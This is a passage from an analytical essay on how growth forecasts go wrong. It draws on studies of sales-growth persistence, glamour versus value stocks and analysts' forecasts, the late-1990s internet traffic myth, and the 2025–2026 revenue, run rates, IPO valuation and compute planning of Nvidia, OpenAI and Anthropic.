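Sales growth persists. Twice as many companies as chance would produce kept their sales growth above the median for five years, and nine times as many as chance would produce did so for ten. Streaks of above-median profit growth were hardly more common than chance would produce. Of the companies with above-median profit growth for three years in a row, 12.5% stayed above the median for the next three, which is exactly the chance rate. For sales growth, the figure was 22.8%.

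Technology and pharmaceutical companies did only a little better. Over five years, 8.5% of them had above-median sales growth every year, and 4.1% had above-median profit growth every year. This comparison favors them, because Chan and colleagues used the median of all companies, including slow-growing ones such as utilities.

Chan and colleagues suggest that customers' tastes change slowly, and that a company can keep its sales rising by opening new branches or offering discounts. Neither guarantees a profit, and high profits attract competitors. This fits what happened to the solar manufacturers. The results therefore support the third premise's claim about revenue better than its claim about profit. However, beating the median is much easier than tripling, so a streak above the median is little evidence of how long a company can keep tripling.

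### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for companies that had grown very fast from a much larger starting point. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had projected that its revenue would grow from an expected $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, and Epoch AI wanted to know whether any company had done something similar.

It found seven American companies in the past fifty years that grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less, not counting growth that came mainly from mergers.

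| Company | Years from $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

Their revenue typically grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year during this period. OpenAI's projection required revenue to grow by factors of 2.3, 2 and 1.6 in successive years. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took only five years, from 2019 to 2024 (adjusted for inflation).

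Doubling in a single year is also rare at this size. Epoch AI found three companies that had more than doubled their revenue from above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice. The drug company Gilead did it in 2014, with a new treatment for hepatitis C, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy did it in 2022, when gas prices soared. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenue levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

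Growing fast at an earlier stage did not guarantee later success either. Apart from OpenAI, four American companies had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, Cheniere and the vaccine maker Moderna. Only Google has reached $100 billion, and none of the others has passed $40 billion.

Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues. It relied largely on answers from AI models and checked some of them by hand, so it may have missed examples. The thresholds are also arbitrary. Nvidia took eight years to grow tenfold, but nearly all of that growth came in two years near the end, starting from about $28 billion. Someone who measured from there would conclude that a very large company can more than quadruple its revenue in two years.

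### When past companies are a poor guide

A list of seven successes can't give a base rate on its own, because it leaves out the companies that reached $10 billion but never got to $100 billion. If 70 companies reached $10 billion in all, the rate would be 10%, and if 700 did, it would be 1%. The list does show the fastest growth between those two levels so far, though a later company could grow faster.

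A lack of past cases is also weaker evidence against a new one than people might think. Suppose 50 comparable companies tried to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years and all failed. The true success rate could still be as high as 6%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of all 50 failing. A 6% chance of a huge success can be worth a lot to an investor, even though failure is the most likely result.

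The choice of comparable companies can also change the answer. Epoch AI limited its main search to American companies so that they would have similar access to markets and capital, which is reasonable but excluded the fastest case it knew of. Growth rates matter too. A company that is already tripling its revenue at $10 billion differs from one that reached that size by growing 20% a year. Since sales growth tends to persist, the faster-growing company has a better chance of growing fast next year than an average for all large companies would suggest.

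Six of the seven companies reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years, partly because the economy has grown and prices have risen, making $100 billion a smaller share of total spending than it used to be. A company today can therefore reach a fixed dollar amount sooner without being any more successful than its predecessors.

It is still safer to start from the base rate and depart from it only as far as specific evidence justifies, such as signed contracts or an estimate of how much customers could spend. People who expect an exception usually have a reason why the company is different, but so did investors in many companies that later slowed down.

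Epoch AI made a rough estimate of this kind for OpenAI. It assumed that work people could do remotely accounts for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy, that AI makes this work 10% more productive, and that OpenAI captures 10% of the gain. That comes to $220 billion a year, more than twice the projected $100 billion. But Epoch AI calls these assumptions speculative, and if the productivity gain and OpenAI's share of it were each 5%, the total would be only $55 billion.

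## What stock analysts and investors get wrong about growth

Economists have compared the growth implied by share prices and forecasts with the growth that followed, and found that investors and analysts extrapolated past growth too far. Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that share prices would triple if investors expected exponential growth instead of linear growth. If he was right, shares in fast-growing companies had been too cheap, and people who bought them should have earned more than people who bought shares in slow-growing companies. In the American stock market, buyers of the fast-growing companies mostly earned less.

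### Glamour and value shares

*Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) ranked companies on the New York and American stock exchanges in two ways every April from 1968 to 1989. One ranking used sales growth over the previous five years, with more weight on recent years. The other used yearly cash flow (here, profit plus depreciation) divided by the company's market value. When this ratio is low, investors are paying a lot for each dollar of cash flow, presumably because they expect it to grow.

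"Glamour" shares were in the top 30% for past sales growth and the bottom 30% for cash flow relative to price. "Value" shares were the reverse, with slow past growth and low prices relative to cash flow. Over the next five years, glamour shares returned an average of 11.4% a year and value shares 22.1%, for cumulative returns of 71% and 171%. Among the larger half of the companies, the gap was still almost 8 percentage points a year.

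| | Glamour | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash flow growth, previous five years | 21.0% | 7.8% |
| Cash flow per dollar invested, at the start | 8.0 cents | 27.9 cents |
| Yearly cash flow growth, next five years | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Yearly cash flow growth, last three of those years | 9.5% | 8.8% |

A dollar invested in glamour shares bought less than a third as much cash flow as a dollar invested in value shares, so glamour shares' cash flow had to grow faster for a long time to make up the difference. At past growth rates, it would have caught up after about 11 years, but the gap in growth rates nearly vanished after two. By the fifth year, a dollar originally invested in glamour shares was producing 13.6 cents of cash flow, compared with 36 cents for value shares. At the growth rates of the last three of those five years, catching up would have taken well over another century.

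Investors correctly expected glamour companies to grow faster for a year or two, but they overestimated how long the faster growth would last. Lakonishok and colleagues think this mistake persists because the early results seem to confirm it. However, they inferred investors' expectations from share prices, which works only if investors wanted about the same return from glamour and value shares.

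### Analysts' growth forecasts

Analysts publish their forecasts, so researchers don't have to infer their expectations from stock prices. La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, found from surveys of these forecasts that analysts' expectations of earnings growth were too extreme. Between 1982 and 1991, the stocks with the most pessimistic forecasts returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those with the most optimistic.

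In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with 20 more years of data. Each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted American shares into ten groups of about 236 companies by analysts' average forecast of growth in earnings per share over the next three to five years. The average forecast was 4% a year in the lowest group and 38% in the highest.

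Over the following year, the lowest group returned 15% on average and the highest 3%. Someone who put $100 into the lowest group and switched to the new lowest group every December would have about $405 after ten years at that rate. Doing the same with the highest group would give $134.

The group with the highest forecasts had a record of fast growth, with earnings per share up 56% over the previous three years, while the lowest group's had fallen 8%. Over the next three years, the highest group's growth slowed sharply. Its average earnings per share rose from 16 cents to 21 cents, when the forecasts had implied 70 cents. The 70 cents seems too high for an average forecast of 38% a year, which would turn 16 cents into only 42. Some of the difference may arise because compounding each company's forecast before averaging gives a higher figure than compounding the average. By either figure,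 actual earnings were at most half of what analysts expected.

Analysts have reasons to flatter companies, and their forecasts were too high even for the lowest group. They might also simply choose forecasts that justify the current share price. To test whether investors shared the analysts' optimism, Bordalo and colleagues checked how share prices moved around earnings announcements. In the years after the optimistic forecasts, prices in the highest group tended to fall relative to the market around these announcements. That suggests investors had believed something like the forecasts and were disappointed.

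These were mostly young companies, listed for about seven years on average, and 31% of them were losing money. The results may not apply well to a very large company that is already very profitable, although the gap in returns was about the same for large and small companies. Chan and colleagues studied how rarely companies keep growing fast, using data from part of the same period. They also found that analysts' growth forecasts were too optimistic and did little to help predict growth.

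### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo and colleagues explain the errors with a theory called diagnostic expectations, in which people overweight outcomes that recent news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still unlikely. For example, a doctor who sees a positive test for a rare disease may think the patient probably has it. The test did raise the chance of the disease, but from such a low level that the patient is probably healthy.

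Let p be the true probability of an outcome after the news, and q its probability without the news. A person with diagnostic expectations gives the outcome a weight of

p × (p/q)^θ

and then scales the weights of all possible outcomes so that they add up to 1. At θ = 0 the person is rational. The larger θ is, the more the person exaggerates whatever the news has made more likely.

Suppose 1% of young companies will become the next Google, but 5% of those whose earnings have just soared will. An analyst with a θ of 0.9, the value Bordalo and colleagues estimated, would put the chance for a company in the second group at about 19%. The analyst is right to raise the estimate from 1%, but should raise it only to 5%. In the version of the model fitted to earnings, this θ makes forecasters react to news about twice as strongly as they should.

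The theory differs from simple extrapolation, in which people project past growth forward. It implies that the highest group should contain more future stars than the others, and it did. Earnings in that group grew about 11% a year over five years, compared with 8% for the rest, and a few companies grew extremely fast. The theory also implies that forecasts should fall back even without bad news, as excitement over the old news fades, and Bordalo and colleagues report that they did.

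They chose the model's parameters using only earnings and forecasts, then checked what it implied for share returns. In the model, returns for the lowest and highest groups differed by 8.6 percentage points a year, against 12 in reality. That is a fairly good result for data not used to fit the model. But analysts in the model are too pessimistic about the lowest group, whereas real analysts were too optimistic. The model's forecasts for the highest group, at 22.5% a year, were also much lower than the real ones.

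### The risk explanation

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French offered another explanation for the high returns on value shares. Investors dislike shares that do poorly in bad times, when people most need their money, so they buy them only at a low price, which leads to high returns on average. If value shares carry this kind of risk, their returns could be high even if investors judge growth correctly.

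Lakonishok and colleagues looked for periods when value shares did worse than glamour shares and found few. Value shares beat glamour shares in 19 of the 22 one-year periods and in every five-year period. In the market's 25 worst months, value shares lost 8.6% on average and glamour shares 10.3%. Value shares moved slightly more with the market, but the researchers calculated that this could explain at most 1 percentage point of the gap of almost 11 points in returns.

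The 22-year record provides limited evidence because the five-year periods overlap, and only four separate ones fit within it. The record also would not include a disaster that investors feared but that never happened.

Risk does not easily explain why the shares with the highest growth forecasts returned less than those with the lowest. Bordalo and colleagues found that the high-forecast shares moved more with the market and did worse in downturns, so they should have returned more. The gap remained statistically significant after the three standard adjustments that Fama and French use for risk, but not after a further adjustment either for profitability or for the tendency of shares that move little with the market to do well. Economists disagree about whether such adjustments measure risk or just describe the same mispricing in another way. *Finance without exotic risk* takes the mispricing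 view, arguing that analysts' measured expectations account for much of what others attribute to risk.

The studies are not independent. Andrei Shleifer co-wrote the first and third, Rafael La Porta wrote the second and co-wrote the third, and the data overlap. Still, while risk could explain the returns, it could not explain why analysts forecast 38% growth for companies that then grew about 10%.

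### Internet traffic and the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, people in the telecoms industry kept repeating that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the figure to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The paper credited it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, and ultimately to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. In a follow-up post, *Re* (Odlyzko, 2010), he added that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Other people turned this into a claim about traffic on the whole internet.

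Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, had disputed the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days at the time. He estimated in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks was roughly doubling each year. It had briefly doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, then returned to its earlier pace. Most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so much of his evidence was indirect. One consultancy thought traffic was tripling each year. Over three years, traffic grows about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, 27-fold if it triples every year, and 8-fold if it doubles every year.

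Odlyzko showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so at that rate it would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate for the whole world, that is 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

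In late 2000, the head of the network company Level 3 told financial analysts that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that the supply of optical fibre in the United States could not possibly keep up. Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* reports that this belief led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. Several of them later went bankrupt. Demand kept growing faster than in most industries, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* warned that even if traffic doubled every year, it would take a long time to absorb the surplus fibre.

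Odlyzko had exact figures for one line, which linked Swiss universities to the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, its traffic grew 88% a year, or about 20-fold in total, while its capacity grew 165% a year, or about 100-fold. Some of the spare capacity was useful, because pages load faster on an emptier line and capacity was getting cheaper. But a company that had borrowed to build a network needed customers to pay for it.

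The people who believed the claim over-extrapolated by assuming that a growth rate from one exceptional period would last. They also seem not to have worked out what it would add up to, or they would have noticed that the result was absurd. People with a poor sense of compounding can therefore keep believing an exaggerated growth rate, because it sounds reasonable if they don't multiply it out.

### Forecasts of Nvidia's revenue

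Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is the best-known recent case of analysts underestimating a company's growth. In May 2023, they expected revenue of about $7 billion for the quarter ending that July. Nvidia then forecast $11 billion and reported $13.5 billion, nearly twice the analysts' original figure.

Analysts' forecasts were still too low in 2026, though by less. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 103% from a year earlier. Both the result and the outlook for the next quarter beat expectations, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

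That outlook was about $130 billion, 12% more than the previous quarter's revenue, but for a quarter with an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Per week, the outlook implies growth of only about 4%, when revenue had just grown 20% in a quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia also assumed no revenue from selling computing chips to Chinese data centres. Wall Street's target was lower than Nvidia's outlook. Both the company and its analysts forecast much slower growth than the recent trend, and Nvidia has an obvious reason to choose a number it can beat.

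None of this is exponential growth bias, because a forecast one quarter ahead involves no compounding. Analysts also restart from the latest revenue every three months, which keeps their errors small. At longer horizons, the same caution leads to much larger errors. Nvidia's revenue was about $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and it grew by an average of 19% a quarter over the following year. An analyst who had expected 10% a quarter would have been 8% too low after one quarter and 28% too low after four. The whole shortfall would have come from underestimating the growth rate, not from a mistake in compounding.

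A run of good surprises is also weak evidence that expectations are still too low. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, companies in the group with the highest growth forecasts had typically beaten investors' expectations for several years before they entered it, and fell short of them afterwards. Nvidia may be an exception, and such exceptions are more common in that group than elsewhere.

Nvidia itself is betting on much more growth. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Its direct costs for the October quarter were about $29 billion. If the commitments mostly cover costs of this kind, they would last more than three years at the current pace, or about a year and a half if costs keep growing 20% a quarter. Nvidia's bet is similar to the one network builders made in the 1990s, but it is funded by large profits instead of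 borrowed money.

### How both errors can occur together

One person can both expect fast growth to last too long and underestimate what it compounds to. Suppose a company's revenue has just doubled to $10 billion. Over the next five years it grows by 100%, 100%, 50%, 20% and 10%, reaching $79 billion. Four forecasters try to predict that figure. Two predict each year's growth rate correctly, and two expect revenue to double every year. In each pair, one compounds the rates correctly, and the other adds them up and applies the total to the original $10 billion.

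| | Compounds correctly | Linearises |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the slowdown | $79 billion | $38 billion |
| Expects doubling every year | $320 billion | $60 billion |

The forecaster who makes both mistakes predicts $60 billion, which is 24% too low. The two forecasters who make one mistake each are further off. Giving the forecaster in the bottom right a spreadsheet would raise the forecast to $320 billion, four times the actual result.

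The errors cancel only by luck. The $60 billion forecast would have been less than a fifth of actual revenue if the company had kept doubling, and three times actual revenue if growth had stopped after the first year, at $20 billion.

People can also be too cautious about the near future and too optimistic about the distant one. Bordalo and colleagues found some evidence that analysts react too little to news when they forecast earnings one or two years ahead, but too much when they forecast growth over three to five years. When analysts had raised a company's long-term growth forecast by 10 percentage points over the previous three years, its growth over the next four years typically fell about 3 points further short of the forecast. The same analysts could therefore underestimate Nvidia's earnings next quarter and overestimate its growth over the next five years.

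### Why share prices don't settle the matter

The three stock-market studies measure whether investors or analysts expect too much growth, not whether they can compound the growth they expect, so none of them tests exponential growth bias. Ensthaler and colleagues' experiment with a fund that triples the market's daily moves comes closer, but the students in it estimated the fund's future value, not what they would pay for it. In a direct test, people would learn a company's growth rate and how long it will last, then estimate what its shares are worth.

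Suppose a share earns $1 a year and its earnings will grow 30% a year for ten years. It pays no dividends and will then sell for 20 times its earnings, and buyers want a return of 10% a year. With compounding, earnings reach $13.79 and the share is worth about $106 today. Someone who assumes earnings rise by 30 cents every year expects them to reach only $4 and would pay about $31, a gap large enough to see easily in an experiment.

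Errors in compounding are invisible in a real market, because nobody knows what growth rate the buyers expect. A buyer who expects 30% a year and compounds correctly will pay $106, and so will a buyer who expects 128% a year but treats growth as linear. If earnings then grow 15% a year, both have paid far too much, and nobody can tell from the price which of them compounded incorrectly.

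## Forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast most AI benchmarks for 2025 fairly well, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue. The survey asked for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI at the end of 2025. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, even though the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, as Epoch AI points out.

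### Why the survey's forecast was too low

The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of December the companies' run rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one. The error therefore splits into two factors:

30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4)

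The left side is 1.9. On the right, the factor from the old starting figure is 1.36 and the factor from the underestimated growth is 1.40, so the two contributed about equally to the error.

However, respondents may have noticed that the starting figure was old. Many of those who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, $4.7 billion in August 2024 becomes $16 billion by December 2025, which was the median forecast. If people reasoned this way, the whole error came from the growth rate they assumed, not from the old figure. Epoch AI's own check also suggests that growth was the main problem, since even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

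Forecasters could have reached a similar number by failing to compound growth. Growth of 4.75-fold in a year is about 13.9% a month. Someone who foresaw that rate but added 13.9% of the starting revenue every month would have forecast $17 billion. Forecasters could also have misread the question and predicted revenue for the whole year instead of the final run rate. If revenue grew steadily during 2025, the three companies together earned about $15 billion that year, so a forecast of the year's total would have been nearly right.

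| How a respondent might have reached about $16 billion | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year from August 2024, compounded correctly | $16 billion |
| Correct forecast of revenue earned during 2025 | $15 billion |
| Correct monthly growth rate, linearised | $17 billion |

The written explanations best support the first of these. Respondents who gave a growth rate usually gave a yearly one, and forecasting one year ahead from a yearly rate requires no compounding. The median was also above the $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion that two- to threefold growth from $4.7 billion would give in a single year, so by the earlier test it does not show exponential growth bias. As for misreading, 9 of the 33 explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only 2 to the full year. But the other 22 were vague and nearly 400 respondents gave no explanation, so there could be a few compounding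 errors or misreadings among them.

### Trends and company projections for 2026

Epoch AI also estimated when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It fitted an exponential curve to each company's run rate, starting when the company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. The 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027, but it covered only noise in the data, not the chance that growth would slow. There was weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year in mid-2025. If so, the curves would cross in December 2026.

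Anthropic overtook OpenAI well before either date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, put the two companies' combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's had more than tripled from $9 billion by then, to about half of the total. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI's was around $40 billion. The extended trend was close for OpenAI and about a third too low for Anthropic. Allowing for a slowdown made the forecast worse, although the slower curve fitted the past data better.

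Both companies had expected slower growth than their trends implied, according to reports of what they told investors.

| | Company's projection for 2026 | Past trend, per year | Growth in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 2.2-fold | 3.4-fold | about 2.4-fold by the end of November |
| Anthropic | 4-fold or less | 10-fold | about 7-fold by the end of July |

The results so far lie between the projections and the trends. The comparison is rough, because the companies may have projected revenue for the whole year, while the last column uses run rates. Anthropic's projection was much too low on either measure. OpenAI's projection was about right, and extrapolating its trend would have given too high a forecast.

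You and Bye found that the two companies' combined revenue growth had sped up every year, from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and a yearly rate of 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Anyone who extended the previous year's growth rate would have guessed too low each time, even if they compounded it correctly.

You and Bye were unsure whether the faster growth would last. Growth may have jumped because AI coding agents became good enough for everyday work around the end of 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had a similar jump after it launched ChatGPT, when its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. If every such improvement starts a new S-curve, total revenue depends on how many more improvements are coming, which can't be predicted from past revenue. You and Bye also noted that growth might already be slowing within 2026. The combined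 run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, and the next doubling took about four months.

Their simplest argument for an eventual slowdown is that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. So either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, but a forecaster can't tell from this which year the slowdown will start.

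### What "80x" meant

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026 and instead saw "80x". That figure is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a full year. It corresponds to revenue roughly tripling in one quarter, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81.

Tenfold growth over a year requires about 1.78-fold growth each quarter. Starting from $9 billion, Anthropic's plan implied a run rate of $16 billion at the end of March. The run rate instead tripled to $27 billion, which was about 1.7 times the planned figure, not eight times. Growing 80-fold over the full year would have taken it to $720 billion.

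Annualising a quarter's growth raises the growth factor to the fourth power, which magnifies any error or the effect of an unusually good month. If revenue had grown 2.5-fold in the quarter instead of threefold, the headline figure would have been 39x instead of 80x. Between the end of March and the end of July, Anthropic's run rate grew at most 2.4-fold, equivalent to at most 14x a year. That still beat the plan but was far below 80x.

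### Anthropic's growth in the third quarter

In late October 2026, Anthropic published audited accounts for the first time, as part of the paperwork for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the latest results from an updated filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | The same growth for a full year |
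|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold |

Third-quarter revenue was also 12 times what it had been a year earlier. That comparison doesn't show the slowdown, because most of the twelvefold growth happened before the quarter began. The 47% is more useful for forecasting the next year, though a single quarter can also be misleading.

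Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, the first quarter in which it added fewer dollars than in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Adding another $6.9 billion would have given a third-quarter forecast of $18.5 billion, which was 9% too high. Compounding the second quarter's 144% growth would have given $28.3 billion, which was 66% too high. The linear forecast was therefore closer, even though linearising is the mathematical mistake.

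Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without those cuts and discounts, growth would have been about 52%. A shortage of computing power may have held sales back, but the published figures don't show how much more customers would have bought.

### OpenAI's shortfall

OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources.

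If $50 billion was 20% less than OpenAI had expected, it had expected about $62.5 billion, or growth of 25% in at most three months. That forecast was plausible given its recent growth. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. At that pace, it would have grown 31% in two months. OpenAI seems to have expected growth to slow, but by less than it did.

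The sources blamed the poor reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. Customers could also easily choose a rival. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for coding, and Google had just released a popular model of its own. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI will keep improving and that people will pay more for it, and still overestimate a particular company's revenue.

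Two flat months are weak evidence about the next few years. OpenAI told Fortune that its run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales were growing rapidly. It is also still ahead of its 2025 projection, which implied revenue of about $30 billion in 2026, since interpolating between its reported run rates suggests roughly $35 billion. So whether OpenAI beat or missed its forecast depends on which forecast one uses.

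### Why run rates mislead

A run rate can be based on revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and the choice matters most for companies that grow fast. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion comes to about $19 billion a year, but its run rate by the end of that quarter was at least $27 billion, because sales were much higher in March than in January. Both figures are correct, but comparing a quarterly figure from one report with a monthly figure from another can show growth that didn't happen.

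OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. According to Landymore, the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products over a year.

A run rate also differs from the revenue a company has earned. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). To match its July run rate of $65 billion over the calendar year, Anthropic would need to earn almost $32 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly twice its third-quarter revenue.

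A run rate also doesn't account for customers who leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, found in the filing that about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came from five customers. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later discovered were breaking its usage rules.

The two companies also count some sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the money. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some similar sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

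In September, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. Mills found that this figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would look like under Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was $50 billion. Combining the figures for August, September and October in one series would have shown a jump from $40 billion to $70 billion and then a fall to $50 billion, when the run rate had actually risen from $40 billion to $50 billion.

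Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As an illustration, if those companies kept 20% of these sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about 10% lower under OpenAI's method, at $15.3 billion. If they kept 40%, it would be about 20% lower.

The accounting method hardly affects a company's growth rate as long as the share of sales through partners stays the same. But it affects comparisons between companies, including the date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If using Anthropic's method would have raised OpenAI's run rate by 40% in the spring, as it did in September, Anthropic moved ahead around June instead of around the end of March. June is closer to Epoch AI's central forecast of August.

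### The price investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, a price above its indicated range that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and by 4 December they traded 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

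Buyers got little control over the company. Each share carries one vote, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the offer price of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times yearly revenue. The earlier valuation example assumed that a company keeps 20% of its revenue as cash once it stops growing. On that example's assumptions, Anthropic's revenue would have to double every year for four years, to about $1.1 trillion, to justify the price. If Anthropic could keep 40%, its revenue would have to double every year for a little under three years, to about $490 billion.

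Doubling revenue in a year is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, even in the third quarter. An investor could therefore expect a sharp slowdown and still think the shares were worth buying. But very few companies of this size have ever doubled their revenue in a year, and Anthropic warned investors that it expects its growth to slow.

### Ordering computing power before knowing demand

AI companies have to act on their revenue forecasts long before they can check them. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic had to order data centres a year or two ahead. If its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion in two years, but he said Anthropic could not safely buy enough computing power for that much revenue. If it did, and the growth came a year late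 or was only fivefold a year, the purchase would bankrupt it.

Amodei gave a simplified example in the same interview that shows why. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half for training new models and half for serving customers, and this supports up to $150 billion of revenue. The company therefore needs about 67 cents of computing power for each dollar of revenue, and has to pay for it even if the customers don't come. The table applies this to three possible orders and ignores all other costs.

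| Order enough for revenue of | Cost per year | Profit if growth is a year late ($100 billion of demand) | Profit if growth is fivefold ($250 billion) | Profit if growth is tenfold ($1,000 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $667 billion | −$567 billion | −$417 billion | $333 billion |
| $250 billion | $167 billion | −$67 billion | $83 billion | $83 billion |
| $100 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion |

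If the company places the largest order and growth falls below tenfold, it loses far more than any lender would be likely to cover. With the middle order, it misses out on $750 billion of sales if growth is tenfold, but it makes a profit and survives.

Now suppose the company's managers give tenfold growth a 60% probability, fivefold growth 25% and a year's delay 15%. On average, the largest order earns $11 billion, the middle one $61 billion and the smallest $33 billion. The managers should choose the middle order, even though it covers only $250 billion of revenue and they think $1 trillion is most likely. An outsider who inferred their forecast from the order would underestimate it by a factor of four.

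Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Extra capacity is worth ordering only if the chance of selling it is greater than its cost as a share of the revenue it would earn. Here that share is 67%, so the managers should order only as much capacity as they are at least 67% sure of selling. The cheaper computing power is relative to revenue, the larger the order should be. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs, including research, came to about 74 cents per dollar of revenue. The newsvendor calculation gives a lost dollar the same weight as a gained dollar, so fear of bankruptcy would justify even more caution.

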